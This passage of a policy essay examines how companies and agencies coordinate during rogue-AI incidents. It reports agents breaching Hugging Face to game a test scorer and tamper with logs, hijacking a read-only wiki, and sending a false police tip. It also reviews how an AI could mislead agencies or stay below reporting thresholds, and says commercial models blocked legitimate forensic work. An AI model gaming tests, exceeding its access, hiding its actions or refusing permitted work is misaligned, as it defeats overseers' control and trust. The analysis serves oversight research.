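The agents also used other companies' services. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services, as well as public sites for sharing text and taking screenshots. Each operator could have seen only part of the attack. The agents seem to have chosen these services because they were useful for storing and relaying data, which would have been enough reason to use them even if one company had run them all.

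### Who investigated, and whom they told

The companies did most of the investigating themselves. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. According to Mission Local, the two groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. The investigation therefore left out much of what a government would want to know about coordination.

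Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible, Fox Business reported. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* says Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, received a briefing. When The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment and the National Cyber Director's office did not immediately reply. California's attorney general later opened an investigation.

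State laws did not clearly require OpenAI to report the breach. California, New York and Illinois all define a reportable "critical safety incident" the same way. Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. On August 10 a California emergency official told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

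Sixteen days later, METR and Redwood published findings that made deception look more likely. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could pass their answers off as legitimate, and they tampered with logs of their actions. A law that requires companies to report an incident only after they establish deception and catastrophic risk will miss some of the incidents that officials most need to examine.

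In this case, log tampering came closest to giving institutions a false account. But the agents' main target was software that graded tests, and misleading that software is very different from setting the FBI against the NSA.

### A German website and a Philadelphia police tip

In the spring of 2026, other OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a German programming site that they had permission only to read. They made more than 18,000 posts, some about how to hide from people, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). OpenAI officials knew about this for weeks without disclosing it, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The company confirmed it only after their story appeared, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

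Helmut Leitner, who lives in Austria and hosts DseWiki and five other affected sites, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. Crowdfund Insider's *Scary* says, citing Reuters, that OpenAI did file a report with the European Commission. If that is right, the company informed a regulator without telling the person whose server its agents had used.

In July a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed this in October. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had the tip and Anthropic had the records showing its source, so neither could easily have understood the incident alone.

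These cases show that companies and authorities were slow to combine information, not that an AI deliberately set agencies against each other. A false tip can mislead an agency, but a single tip to one police department is not evidence of a plan to divide several agencies.

### What the exercises tested

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour rogue-AI exercise run four times for RAND in 2025. Across the four sessions, 50 participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, 11 of them in one session, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

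In the first half, an unexplained cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

In every run, the players' choices depended on who they thought had launched the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, and they could hardly do both. An AI that gave agencies conflicting evidence about the culprit could do real damage just by prolonging the argument. The players identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted a response plan written before the crisis.

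The exercises are weak evidence about rivalry. Smith and colleagues report no turf disputes, but the players had no real budgets or careers at stake and were free to depart from their agencies' interests. The AI in the scenario never communicated with anyone, so it could not tell two agencies different stories. The organizers also settled the question of blame after a week of game time, whereas a real AI might be able to keep it unresolved.

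In 2026, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France took part in similar exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safeguards.

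Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also couldn't judge FlowGPT independently and had to rely on what its developer told them. California's officials were in much the same position after the Hugging Face breach. But the European scenario involved criminals misusing an AI, so the AI was not trying to evade anyone. Each session also simulated only one cabinet, so the sessions provide little evidence of how the three governments would work together.

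### Preparing a response in advance

Naming a lead agency before a crisis is the most common proposal. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommended CAISI as the interagency lead for AI risks, but the White House did not give CAISI that role in June 2026. CNAS also wanted regular exercises with companies and a way to review incidents. Naming CAISI the lead would not be enough, because it has no power to order a shutdown.

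Mengesha and colleagues tried to identify which preparations are worth making without predicting which crisis will come. They assembled 28 scenarios, including several in which people lose control of an AI, and 65 capabilities a government might need. For each pairing of scenario and capability, they asked whether the capability would help, whether anything could replace it, and whether a competent government could improvise it. Coordination ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, so they recommend choosing in advance a lead institution for each type of crisis.

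However, coordination was rarely decisive. When the team counted only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis at an acceptable cost, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing an AI already in use qualified in 32 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because the team itself did the rating and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each.

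In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute. Suppose a response needs all 12, and each works or fails independently of the others. If coordination works half the time and the other 11 each work 90 percent of the time, the response succeeds about 16 percent of the time. Raising coordination to 90 percent increases this to about 28 percent, so the response would still usually fail.

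Agreed thresholds could save the time that the European officials lost. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, after a severe alarm about a model, its on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI had treated the June 27 alarm as severe, this rule would probably have stopped the run.

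An AI that knows how serious an incident must be to trigger an investigation can stay just below that threshold, as a human adversary could, so officials should also investigate some smaller incidents at random.

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report a wider range of incidents, including some that caused no harm. In an emergency, a company could send a short notice first and the details later. This seems a sensible compromise, because the people who understand the problem are usually busy trying to fix it. Officials would also need powers to investigate and permission to share what they learn. Some state laws restrict what the state can share about companies' internal use of AI, even though the federal government would usually lead on a national security threat. OpenAI now supports tougher rules too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once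 fought*.

### Whether divided authority protects

Concentrating authority is also risky. If only one body could shut down dangerous AI systems, an AI that misled that body would face no other check, and neither would a person who took control of the body.

Having several agencies protects against a misaligned AI when any one of them can order a shutdown, but helps the AI when each can veto one. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of misleading any one of five agencies, independently of the others. If any agency can order a shutdown, the AI has to mislead all five, and its chance of doing so is about 0.03 percent. If all five have to agree, misleading one is enough, and the AI's chance rises to about 67 percent. However, letting each agency act alone also leads to more false alarms.

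An AI that gives agencies conflicting accounts is also more likely to be caught when more agencies are involved. Five agencies form ten pairs. If each pair has an independent 10 percent chance of comparing accounts, the chance that at least one pair does so is about 65 percent. With only two agencies, it is 10 percent.

These benefits shrink if the agencies are not really independent. Five agencies could all be misled at once if they use the same AI model to read their reports, or if they rely on one developer's account of its own model, as several agencies once relied on Curveball's stories. A government that counts on having several agencies for protection should make sure that at least some of them use different tools and sources.

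AI could also help defenders combine evidence. Hugging Face's AI tools first detected the intrusion by connecting separate warning signals. Its AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Hugging Face had first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. Agencies would do well to arrange access to a suitable model before they need one. These tools could analyze only the data that Hugging Face had. OpenAI held the rest, so neither company could use all the data until one contacted the other.

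A very capable AI might not need gaps between institutions. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face through leaked credentials and software flaws, which would have worked just as well even if one agency had been responsible for all of American cybersecurity. In under 13 hours, on a weekend, they went from running code on one part of the company's systems to having administrator access across several clusters. Many of the RAND players thought that once a rogue AI had spread as widely as the one in their scenario, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

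This is a good reason to spend more on securing computers than on reorganizing agencies, but coordination can still help. OpenAI's internal team noticed agents on the internet more than six weeks before the break-in. A warning that reached the right people during those weeks could have stopped the tests, but after July 11 it would have had to reach them within hours.
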